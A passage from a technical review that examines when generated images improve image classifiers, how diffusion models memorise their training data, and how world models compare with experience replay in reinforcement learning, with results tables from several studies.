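| BloodMNIST, own-data | 1,200 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
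| | 6,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-100, own-data | 6,500 | 36 | more than 10 |
| | 26,000 | 33 | more than 5 |
| ImageNet-100, Stable Diffusion 3 | 6,500 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| | 26,000 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Wang and colleagues state that it always takes more generated images than real ones to get the same gain in accuracy. Their own formula contradicts this for CIFAR-10 with 25,000 training images and BloodMNIST with 6,000, where it gives 0.8 and 0.6 generated images per real image. Their experiments support the statement, not the formula. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding 25,000 real images raised accuracy from 89.87% to 93.42%. Adding 25,000 images from a generator trained on the classifier's own training data raised it to 92.33%, and adding 50,000 raised it to 93.37%.

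Part of the problem is probably how they fitted the constants. For each real set, they also estimated the value of tripling and quadrupling it. Quadrupling 25,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 100,000, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images, so the fit relied on accuracies that nobody could have measured. For the ImageNet-100 example, the runs suggest that a developer would need between 18,000 and 37,000 Stable Diffusion images to match the doubling, and that the own-data generator would not match it at any amount tested.

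The one real exception to the statement is on ImageNet-100. Adding 650 own-data images to 6,500 photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.4 points, while adding 650 more photographs raised it by 4.3. Own-data images also did better than photographs when 2,600 of either were added to 26,000 photographs. The ResNet-50's advantage from own-data images was about a point or less in both cases, so it may be chance. With a vision transformer, the added photographs did better both times.

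The training schedule affects these rates too. On CIFAR-10 and BloodMNIST, Wang and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so adding generated images also lengthened training, which may account for some of the images' apparent value. On ImageNet-100, they used the same 120,000 steps for every training set of 13,000 images or more, so longer training can't explain the gains from 26,000 photographs upwards.

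### More real images help one kind of generator and not the other

On CIFAR-10, which generator helped more depended on the number of real images. The table shows how many points a ResNet-110 gained from adding one generated image per real image, and what share of its errors this removed.

| Real images | Accuracy without generated images (%) | Own-data generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
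| 500 | 33.17 | 4.1 (6% of errors) | 7.4 (11%) |
| 5,000 | 74.20 | 7.3 (28%) | 4.8 (19%) |
| 25,000 | 89.87 | 2.5 (24%) | 1.1 (11%) |
| 50,000 | 93.42 | 1.9 (29%) | 0.7 (10%) |

With 50 photographs per class, the own-data generator produced images of cats and dogs that a person could hardly recognise, and Stable Diffusion was the better source of samples. With 5,000 or more photographs, the own-data generator was better. Its gain in percentage points shrank as the classifier improved, but its samples still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

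The mixture bound suggests that this is because the mismatch between generated and real images must be smaller for generated images to help when the real set is larger. Stable Diffusion's mismatch with CIFAR-10, which includes some ships shown from the inside, stays the same as the real set grows. A generator trained on the developer's own photographs has more to learn from as the developer adds more, so its mismatch can fall.

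Own-data generators need more data to catch up on harder images. On ImageNet-100, the own-data generator gave a ResNet-50 about half of Stable Diffusion 3's gain at every size: 8.3 points against 15.2 with 6,500 photographs, 4.2 against 9.5 with 26,000, and 0.7 against 1.5 with 130,000. These gains do not support Wang and colleagues' claim, which they base on fitted constants, that own-data generators scale better here too. The own-data generator closed part of the gap only for the vision transformer, where its gain rose from 6% to 60% of Stable Diffusion's.

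The quality of a generator trained on outside data also matters less when there are more photographs. Wang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2, prompted with one plain sentence, with Stable Diffusion 3, prompted with varied captions, on ten animal classes. A classifier trained on 13,000 images from the newer model and no photographs scored 71.9%, 12 points more than one trained on images from the older model. When they added 13,000 photographs to each training set, both classifiers scored 94.1%.

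At the other extreme, the real set contains no images of the test classes. Wang and colleagues trained an image encoder on photographs of half the ImageNet-100 classes and tested it on the other half, matching images to class names through a frozen language model. Accuracy was 8.9% with photographs alone. It rose to 20.9% when they added one generated image of the missing classes for every ten photographs, and to 39.2% with one for every photograph. An own-data generator cannot help in this case, because its training data contains no images of the missing classes either.

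### Accuracy with a fifth to all of the real data

Kua and Song varied the size of the real set more finely and used more classifiers. They kept 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each benchmark's training images, retrained every generator on those images, and added one generated image per real one. The table shows how many points of accuracy the score-based generator's samples added on the two CIFAR datasets, whose full real sets have 45,000 images each. The last two rows give Kua and Song's estimated lower bound on the mismatch.

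| | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Estimated mismatch, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
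| Estimated mismatch, CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Most of the gains were larger with less data, even though the generator was worse. ResNet-18 gained with 9,000 real images and lost a little with 45,000. The classifier had more to gain with fewer real images, and this outweighed the poorer quality of the samples.

For ConvNeXt-V2 on CIFAR-100, by contrast, the gain grew fourfold as the real set grew. With 90 real images per class, the model scored only 24.6%. At that size the generator had little to learn from, and the classifier took few training steps because it trained for a fixed 100 epochs. Either could explain why doubling the training set with poor samples helped little.

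These runs also directly test the claim that real images help more than generated ones. Training on 20% of the photographs plus an equal number of generated images uses as many images and steps as training on 40% of the photographs. On both CIFAR datasets, every classifier did better with 40% of the photographs than with 20% plus images from any of the generators. The same was true of 80% compared with 40% plus generated images. The smallest gap was for ConvNeXt-V2 on CIFAR-10, which reached 71.04% with the extra photographs and 71.01% with the score-based samples.

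The score-based samples beat conventional augmentation at every dataset fraction for three of the four classifiers. For ResNet-18, conventional augmentation was better at every fraction, including the smallest, so a small real dataset does not by itself make a generator worth training.

Kua and Song point out that some of the mismatch at small sizes may come from too little training. They trained each generator for the same number of epochs, so a generator with a fifth of the data also had a fifth of the training steps. The effect was largest on MNIST, where the diffusion model's estimated mismatch rose from 0.13 with all the data to 0.72 with a fifth of it. Its samples then lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 99.09% to 98.55%. The VAE had a mismatch of only 0.06 with the same data.

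### When a generator copies its training images

A generator trained on few images can also fail by reproducing them, which researchers call *memorisation*. If every sample is a copy, adding eight samples per photograph amounts to training on the photographs for longer.

Diffusion models have a built-in tendency to memorise. The network learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one, $y$. If the training images are $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of those images:

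$$\hat x(y) = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y - a_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The training images closest to $y$ get the most weight. As sampling removes the noise and σ shrinks, all the weight shifts to the nearest image, and sampling ends at a copy of it. A diffusion model produces new images only because its network does not reach this optimum.

Whether a generative model gets close to the true data distribution depends largely on the number of training images. Kadkhodaie (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on non-overlapping parts of the same dataset. With enough images in each part, the two learned nearly the same distribution, and their samples differed from the training images. Networks that had memorised their training images could not have agreed, since they had none in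 common. The agreement also means that the samples reflected the dataset as a whole, as useful samples should.

The change from copying to producing new images can be abrupt. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the share of samples that were not copies, for models trained on cosmological images. For one network the share rose from 34% with 512 training images to 100% with 1,024. For a larger network it rose from 17% to 84%. Each network had a fixed training budget, so it passed over the smaller sets many more times, which partly determined where the change occurred. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) finds the same effect of network size on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. Models with more parameters can store more images and need a larger training set before they stop copying.

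*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) gives one account of the mechanism, in which the model rebuilds a training image if the noisy evidence available to each pixel is enough to identify that image. Identification gets harder with more training images, more noise, or a smaller observed part of the picture for each pixel. Earlier theory had implied that escaping memorisation would take a number of images exponential in the number of pixels, which no dataset could supply, but real networks escape it with far fewer.

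Training time also matters. According to the review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a diffusion model produces mostly noise early in training, then new samples with the right statistics, and finally, if the network is large enough and trains for long enough, copies of its training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), by Bonnaire and colleagues, attributes the delay before copying to the dynamics of training, which act as a hidden regulariser. Their theory predicts that this delay grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a developer with more images has longer to stop training while the model still produces new samples.

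In practice, training may stop before this phase ends. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports difficulty finding a CIFAR-10 set-up that gave both reasonable images and eventual copying within a practical training budget. Models copied easily when trained on very small sets, while ordinary training on large sets produced no copies.

The risk for a classifier is therefore greatest when the real set is small and a large generator is trained on that same set for a long time. Developers also want extra images most when the real set is small. The ImageNet-100 runs with 6,500 photographs fit this description, since Wang and colleagues trained a very large diffusion model on them. Adding one generated image per photograph gave a gain of 8.3 points, and adding ten gave only 10.5. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the generated images were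 copies of the training photographs. They attribute the result to low variety, because images from the generator trained on all of ImageNet-100 scored 1.17 on a measure of variety within each class, compared with 2.09 for real photographs.

Developers can check for copies by finding the most similar training image for each sample and comparing that similarity with the usual similarity between neighbouring training images. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) proposes a measure called *model information*, which is how much information a sample carries about which trained model, and hence which training set, produced it. It is low when separately trained models produce nearly the same distribution and high when each copies its own training images. Model information resembles the unmeasured dependence term in the mixture bound and takes fairly little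 compute, so researchers could now measure something close to that term.

### Adding more generated images: ordinary test sets

Wang and colleagues' formula implies that each generated image helps less than the one before. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 photographs, the first 5,000 images from a generator trained on those photographs added 7.3 points, and the fifth batch of 5,000 added 0.6.

On ImageNet, adding too many generated images lowered accuracy. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Imagen generator on ImageNet and generated up to nine images per photograph. They then trained a ResNet-50 on both the photographs and the samples. The table shows its accuracy in percent for samples generated at two resolutions and shrunk to the same size before training.

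| Generated images per real one | Made at 256 × 256 pixels | Made at 1024 × 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.39 | 76.39 |
| 1 | 77.61 | 78.12 |
| 2 | 77.16 | 77.48 |
| 3 | 76.52 | 76.75 |
| 4 | 76.09 | 76.34 |
| 9 | 75.04 | 73.70 |

Accuracy was highest with one generated image per photograph and fell below the baseline with four. Azizi and colleagues describe the improvement as significant up to four or five times the size of the real set. But with three generated images per photograph, the gain was only 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from the baseline's chance variation of 0.2 points.

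At a ratio of nine generated images per photograph, nine tenths of the training set comes from the generator, so the classifier fits the generator's errors as much as the photographs. Azizi and colleagues also suspect bias in the generator. When they repeated the experiment with images of 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy was still rising at that ratio. Small images contain less detail, so the generator has less to get wrong and extra images can add more.

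Accuracy does not always peak at one generated image per photograph. With balanced batches and an unmodified generator, Yu and colleagues saw it rise up to six per photograph.

All twelve classifiers that Azizi and colleagues tested improved when trained with one generated image per photograph, but the more accurate ones usually improved less. A ResNet-50 gained 1.8 points and the strongest convolutional network gained 0.3, which is consistent with the ceiling on any gain.

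Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, removed the photographs to see how generated images scale by themselves. They trained vision transformers on sets of 125,000 to 64 million images from Stable Diffusion, Imagen or a third text-to-image model, Muse, and measured the loss on real ImageNet photographs. Up to about 4 million images, the loss $L$ followed a power law in the number of images $D$:

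$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

The exponent $k$ measures how quickly the loss falls as images are added. In a hypothetical example, halving the loss takes 32 times as many images when $k = 0.2$, but fewer than 6 times as many when $k = 0.4$. Real ImageNet photographs had a higher $k$ than images from any of the generators. Better prompts and lower guidance raised $k$ for generated images, but it remained lower than for real photographs.

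The curve flattened past 4 million images. Fan and colleagues suspected that the classifier had become too small to use the extra data, and with a larger transformer the trend did continue to about 8 million. Classifier size does not explain the difference from real photographs, which they attribute to classes the generators cannot draw properly. Generated images scaled better than photographs for oxen and station wagons, but adding more hardly helped for tiger cats and vine snakes because the extra images were wrong as well.

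They also varied the size of the real set by training CLIP models on between 1 million and 371 million image–caption pairs from LAION. Each model was trained on the real images, on Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions, or on a mixture that picked one of the two at random for each caption at each step. The mixture did not lengthen training, because the number of captions stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 15 classification tasks for which the models had no specific training.

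| Captions (millions) | Generated images | Real images | Both | Gain from adding generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 21.0 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 1.1 |
| 371 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 0.4 |

This is the clearest evidence that the advantage of a generator trained on outside data shrinks as the real set grows, since the captions and the number of steps were equal. Stable Diffusion had learned from web images of the same kind. A model trained on 1 million captions gains a good deal from what Stable Diffusion learned, but one trained on 371 million has already learned most of it from the real images.

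On test images like the training photographs, the gains should be largest when the real training set is small, and one generated image per real one is a safe starting point. Adding more can help, but only if the generator is accurate or the training procedure limits the share of generated images in each batch.

### Adding more generated images: shifted test sets

Fan and colleagues tested the same classifiers, each trained only on real or only on generated images, on shifted data. On ImageNet-V2, real images again scaled better. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch the difference narrowed, and a classifier trained on enough images from Muse did better than one trained on ImageNet's photographs. Part of this advantage may come from size, since the Muse sets had up to 8 million images and ImageNet has only 1.3 million.

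The choice of prompts mattered more here than how closely the generator's images matched ImageNet. Fan and colleagues compared captions written from real ImageNet photographs with the 80 CLIP templates. The templates scaled worse on ordinary ImageNet images but gave better results on renditions and sketches, which some of the templates mention by name. The best prompts for a large generated set therefore depend on the test images.

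Bansal and Grover varied the sizes of both the real and generated training sets. They trained three classifiers on 25%, 50% or 100% of ImageNet-100's 130,000 photographs, combined with Stable Diffusion images equal to 50%, 100% or 200% of that number. Average accuracy on the four shifted test sets rose when they enlarged either the real or the generated set and kept the other fixed. It was still rising at the largest sizes they tried.

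The largest mixture took four times as many steps as the smallest, so longer training may explain part of the rise. Another of their experiments, on the full ImageNet, avoids this problem. It held the training set at 1.3 million images and replaced a growing share of the photographs with generated ones, so every ResNeXt-50 took the same number of steps. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose at first as the generated share grew, then fell by about 15 points when the share went from three quarters to all.

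The classifier therefore gained on shifted images even though it had fewer photographs and no extra training. Accuracy collapsed in the last step, which shows how much the remaining photographs contributed. Effective robustness rose throughout, even in that step, which is another reason not to choose a mixture by that score.

Under a shift, the useful size of the generated set depends on what the images show. If they show a kind of picture that the test contains and the photographs lack, such as sketches, adding more of them keeps helping for longer than on ordinary tests. They remain useful even when the real set is large, because adding photographs does not add sketches. The mixture still needs some photographs, however. For own-data generators, none of these experiments both varied the size of the training set and tested on a natural shift. Since samples from these generators imitate the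 photographs, the results on ordinary test images are probably the best guide to how they would perform under a shift.

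## World models: imagined experience compared with stored experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions instead of from labelled examples. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a position in a maze, and chooses an *action*, such as moving left. The environment then gives it a new state and a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. Many methods also learn a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the value function of the best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

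$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a common method, starts with arbitrary values. After each *transition* (a state, an action, a reward and a next state), it moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the right side of the equation.

### Dyna

Acting in a real environment can be slow and expensive, so it helps to learn as much as possible from each step. Richard Sutton's Dyna, introduced in 1990, does this with a world model. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that works roughly as follows:

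1. The agent takes an action in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates its values and policy from this transition.
3. It updates the world model from the same transition.
4. It picks a state, chooses an action, gets the reward and next state from the world model, and updates its values and policy as if the transition were real. It does this $k$ times, then returns to step 1.

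Sutton tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward only at the goal. With $k = 100$, the agent had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With $k = 0$, which is ordinary trial and error, it improved much more slowly. On the first trip, both agents learned only that the final step into the goal was good. The trial-and-error agent extended this knowledge back by one step on each later trip, while the agent with a world model had, by halfway through its second trip, worked out a route covering much of the maze. The imagined steps added no new facts about the maze, but let the agent work out more of the consequences of what it had already observed.

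The world model corresponds to the generator in the classifier experiments, the policy or value function to the learner, the agent's stored transitions to the real training set, and $k$ to the mixing ratio. A world model trained only on the agent's own experience is an own-data generator. Unlike an image classifier, however, an agent keeps collecting real data, and a better policy takes it to different states. Imagined experience can therefore lead to new information later, even though it contains none itself.

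### Replay as a perfect model of the past

An agent can also reuse its experience without a world model, by storing its real transitions and training on them repeatedly, which is called *experience replay*. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) point out in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that the store is itself a kind of model, because it returns exactly what happened when the agent tried a given action in a given state. If a learned world model reproduced every stored transition perfectly, and the agent used it only to regenerate those transitions, training would be the same as with replay. Learned models make mistakes, so one would expect them to do no better than replay when they start from stored states. In the simplest case, where the model and the value function are both linear, fitting a model and then solving for the values gives the same result as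 fitting the values directly to the data.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games. An earlier study had compared SimPLe, an agent that learned only from a world model's imagined play, with Rainbow, an agent that uses replay. SimPLe had about 100,000 real steps per game, equivalent to two hours of play. Rainbow's developers had chosen its settings for 50 million steps, so van Hasselt's team adjusted it for scarce data. Their version trained after every step instead of every fourth, started learning earlier, and added up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on its value estimates. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, scored about 25% higher after 100,000, and did better in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

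As with conventional augmentation for images, a baseline with unsuitable settings had made generated data look better than it was. However, Rainbow and SimPLe differ in much more than the source of their training data, so the result shows only that a good agent with replay can beat one particular agent with a world model. It doesn't show that adding a world model to the same agent would be useless.

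Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that imagined transitions can make learning unstable. Their example has two states and every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The value function has a single weight $w$ and gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$. If each state leads to either state with equal probability, the next state is worth $1.5w$ on average. With γ = 0.99, an update from state 1 moves its value from $w$ towards $1.485w$, which pushes the weight further from zero. An update from state 2 moves its value from $2w$ towards $1.485w$, which pushes the weight towards zero. If more than about 68% of the updates start from state 1, the weight grows without limit.

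With a world model, the starting states come from stored experience but the next states come from the model, so the model may lead to a state more or less often than training starts from it. Uniform replay of whole episodes avoids this mismatch, because the stored transitions start from each state as often as they lead to it. For linear value functions, van Hasselt and colleagues prove that replay is stable and that training with a model can diverge. They add that divergence is not inevitable, since SimPLe, which trains with a model, was stable enough to learn well.

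They also suggest using a world model to look ahead from the agent's current state and choose an action, which replay cannot do if the agent has never been in that state. Another use is to run the model backwards to predict which states might have led to a stored one. A bad prediction then changes the value of an imaginary state, which does less harm than changing the value of a real one.

### Why learning a model first can help

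Stored transitions record only the action the agent took in each state. A world model can also predict what would have happened after a different action, even if it starts only from stored states. But a value function can generalise to untried actions too, so it is not obvious why generalising through a model should work better.

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, answer this with a theorem. Suppose we know the reward function and have a list of possible environments, one of which is the real one. Each environment has its own best value function. We want to use recorded transitions to eliminate as many of these value functions as possible, and there are two ways to do it:

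- **Fit the values directly.** Keep every value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on each recorded transition. This is close to running Q-learning on replayed data until it converges.
- **Learn the model first.** Eliminate every environment that contradicts a recorded transition, and keep the value functions of the environments that remain.

Learning the model first never leaves more candidate value functions than fitting values directly, and sometimes leaves fewer. This is because a value function that is correct for an environment consistent with the recorded transitions must satisfy the Bellman equation everywhere, including on those transitions.

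The proof that it can leave fewer relies on an environment with a countdown and two switches. The agent gets a reward of 1 if both switches are on when the countdown reaches zero. One action flips switch A, another flips switch B, and a third does nothing. The agent does not know the actions' effects at first, but it knows that each switch's next position depends only on that switch's current position and the action. The data consist of six transitions, which show the effect of each action when both switches are off and when both are on.

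Those six transitions are enough to work out what every action does, so learning the model first leaves only the correct value function. Fitting values directly also allows at least one wrong value function, which is 0 everywhere except in the final state with both switches on. All six transitions happen early in the countdown, earn no reward and lead to states that this function also values at 0, so it satisfies the Bellman equation on all of them. It would be correct in an environment where the switches always turned themselves off. The transitions contradict that, but the Bellman equation doesn't detect the contradiction because it compares only values and rewards.

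The advantage disappears if the model is a plain lookup table, in which any action in any state could lead anywhere. We then can't learn anything about untried actions from recorded transitions. Any value function that fits the data is correct for some table, because we can keep the recorded entries and choose the others to match the function. In this case, van Hasselt and colleagues are right that a learned model adds nothing to replay.

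The gain therefore comes from a true assumption about the environment, that the switches do not affect each other. Young and colleagues compare it with Ng and Jordan's finding that naive Bayes can beat logistic regression on small training sets. They also note that the theorem is limited because it assumes that the real environment is on the list and that both approaches begin with the same knowledge. Neural networks do not eliminate candidates from a list, so only experiments can show whether they benefit in the same way.

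### From mazes with one wall to mazes with two

Young and colleagues tested neural networks on 3-by-3 mazes with the goal in the top left corner. The agent lost one point for each step until it reached the goal. The training data always included every possible transition in mazes with a single wall. The test mazes had two walls, and the researchers varied how much data from those mazes they added to the training set.

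The experiment compared three agents that used the same Q-learning method. One trained on replayed transitions, one on single imagined steps, and one on imagined rollouts of ten steps. All rollouts started from stored states, and every update used 320 transitions, whether real or imagined. An agent succeeded if, in every cell of the test maze, it chose the best action in most of its 30 training runs.

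| Training data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the moves from the cell furthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

With every transition available, the world model has nothing to add. Replay already covers every action in every cell.

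When the replay agent has stored only the path to the goal, it has no examples of wrong turns. In one of the test mazes, the best move from the bottom middle cell is to the right, because a wall blocks the way up. In every one-wall maze, moving right from that cell is worse than moving up. This holds even if the cell above is blocked, because bumping into the wall wastes one step while moving right wastes two. The value network applies this pattern to the two-wall maze, where it is wrong. The world model can correct the error by predicting that moving up leaves the agent where it is. This prediction depends only on the agent's position and whether the next cell has a wall, and the model learns it from the one-wall mazes. Each missing transition is one action away from a stored state, so a single imagined step is enough.

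When the only data comes from the furthest cell, single-step rollouts only reproduce transitions already in the store. Ten-step rollouts can go from that cell through the rest of the maze to the goal, so the agent can learn about cells for which it has no data from that maze.

None of the agents succeeds without data from the test mazes. The walls do not move during an episode, so a rollout that starts in a one-wall maze stays in a one-wall maze. The world model would probably predict movement in a two-wall maze correctly, but no rollout starts in one. Young and colleagues suggest training another generator to produce new starting states, although it might only reproduce the mazes in its training data. Alternatively, the agent could use the world model to plan its moves once it is in the new maze.

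This is a small, hand-built test, but it shows that a world model can generalise correctly where a value function trained on the same data does not. Nobody had built the rule about walls into the network. The failure in the last row resembles a limit in image generation, where methods that edit real photographs can vary what is in them but need a suitable photograph to start from.

### Environments with and without structure

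Young and colleagues then let the agents collect their own data in four larger environments:

- **ProcMaze** creates a new random maze for every episode, so the agent always faces mazes it has probably never met.
- **ButtonGrid** has buttons scattered on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Stepping on a button switches it on or off, and the agent gets a reward when all of them are on.
- **PanFlute** has $n$ pipes of different lengths. Each action sends a signal up one pipe, and the agent gets a reward when signals reach the ends of all the pipes at the same moment. This requires one exact sequence of $n$ actions, which random actions produce with probability $1/n^n$. With nine pipes, that is about one in 387 million.
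- **OpenGrid** is an empty grid with a goal in one corner.

The rules in ProcMaze, ButtonGrid and PanFlute break down into simple parts. A wall blocks the agent in the same way whatever the rest of the maze looks like, and each pipe works independently of the others. OpenGrid has no such structure because it gives each of the agent's positions an unrelated label, so the world model has to memorise each transition separately.

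In the high-data runs, agents took a million real steps with one update per step. In the low-data runs, they took 100,000 real steps with ten updates per step, so the total number of updates was the same. Each rollout lasted ten steps.

In ProcMaze and ButtonGrid with plenty of data, agents with neural world models clearly beat replay once the tasks were complex enough. This was true of both a simple model and a more elaborate one that compresses each state into a set of categories. With less data, the simple model's lead over replay grew, while the more elaborate model did much worse, probably because its flexibility requires more examples. In the high-data runs, the simple model did badly with one or three buttons, possibly because few buttons meant few examples of a button in each cell.

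In OpenGrid, which was tested only with low data, the simple model did worse than replay, and the gap widened as the grid grew. This agrees with the theorem. When there is no structure to exploit, the model can at best memorise the stored transitions, and it does so imperfectly.

On some of the harder versions of PanFlute, agents trained with a learned world model surprisingly did better than an agent trained with a perfect one. The real reward is zero until every pipe-end is active, so the agent gets no sign that it is getting closer. The learned models wrongly predicted a small reward when most of the pipe-ends were active, which rewarded the agent for progress. Young and colleagues tested this by freezing copies of the simple model at different stages of training and using each to train a new agent. Agents learned fastest with a half-trained model. A model's errors can therefore be useful,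 much as a biased generator's smoothing can be, but only if they happen to guide the agent towards the real reward.

This evidence is stronger than the Atari comparison because the agents differed only in where their training transitions came from. Young and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the amount of exploration separately for each agent, and ran each setting 30 times. But they chose three of the environments to suit a world model. They also made the rewarding states occasionally appear at random, so that every agent could discover their value. Without this help, the model-based agents generally did worse, and replay overtook them in the high-data version of PanFlute.

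### How errors compound over a rollout

The ten-step rollouts worked in these small environments because the models were accurate. Each imagined step starts from the result of the previous one, so a mistake carries over into everything that follows. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, about 14% of its rollouts contain an error after 15 steps and 87% after 200. Once a rollout reaches an unrealistic state, the model is predicting from something unlike its training data, so further errors become more likely.

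Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, studied how long rollouts should be. They used *branched rollouts*, which start from a stored real state and run for $k$ steps under the current policy. They proved a lower bound on the total reward η that a policy collects in the real environment, given the amount $η_{branch}$ that it collects in branched rollouts:

$$\eta \ge \eta_{branch} - \frac{2r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi + k(1-\gamma)\epsilon_m\right]$$

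Here $r_{max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. The term $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, as the largest total variation distance between their action distributions in any state. The term $\epsilon_m$ is an upper bound on the model's error, measured as the average total variation distance between its predictions and the real outcomes in the states that the current policy visits.

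The term with $\epsilon_\pi$ is the penalty for using old data, since the stored states come from an earlier policy. It shrinks as rollouts get longer, because more of the training data reflects the current policy. The penalty for model error grows with every step. Going from no imagined steps to one reduces the old-data penalty by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon_\pi$ and adds $(1-\gamma)\epsilon_m$ for model error, so the model is worth using only if $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if the model's error is 90% of the policy's change, and 69 steps if it is 50%.

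Developers usually know only the model's error on data from the old policy, so an earlier version of the bound rests on the assumption that the error could rise by $2\epsilon_\pi$ under the new policy. Under that assumption, the best rollout length is always zero, even if the model is perfect on the old data. Janner and colleagues then measured how the error of real models changes as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data, which justifies short rollouts.

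Like the bound for classifiers, this bound is far too pessimistic numerically. With γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the bound without any imagined steps subtracts $2{,}000\,r_{max}$, although no policy can collect more than $100\,r_{max}$. The bound is useful only for showing how the two kinds of error trade off.

Janner and colleagues used this idea in Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which they tested on simulated robots. MBPO trains an *ensemble* of world models, a group of separately trained networks, and picks one at random for each prediction. It uses the rollouts to train Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that normally learns from replay. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

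Extra training alone seems to explain little of MBPO's gain. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, but giving SAC a similar number on replayed data sped up its learning only slightly on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best setting on Hopper lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well even though the model was still fairly accurate, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollout length to how reliable the model seems to be at each point.

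### The same method on a similar benchmark

MBPO's success did not carry over to another set of simulated robots. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, confirmed that MBPO beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection that Janner and colleagues had used. They then tested MBPO with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. On six of them, MBPO never did better than a random policy, while SAC learned normally. Compounding errors could not be the cause, because the rollouts were only one step long.

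The models' predictions were worse in the six failed tasks. The error of a single prediction stayed above 25% of the size of the true value, and above 100% in the tasks with the hopping robot. In the Gym tasks, it settled well below 25%. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several remedies without success and concluded that the gap was fundamental.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced much of MBPO's failure to two details of how it trains its world model. First, the model predicts the state and the reward together, and in the tasks where MBPO failed, the rewards were so small in comparison that training mostly ignored them. The model therefore predicted rewards close to zero. Imagined transitions made up most of each training batch, so these predictions outweighed the real rewards, and the agent learned that none of its actions earned much reward. Second, the model predicted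 the change in state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions less certain.

Correcting both details let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, while keeping its results on Gym. On the task examined most closely, neither correction was enough alone. Variants of MBPO that reject uncertain predictions failed in the same way until they had the same corrections. This failure is the reinforcement learning counterpart of a generator producing mislabelled images.

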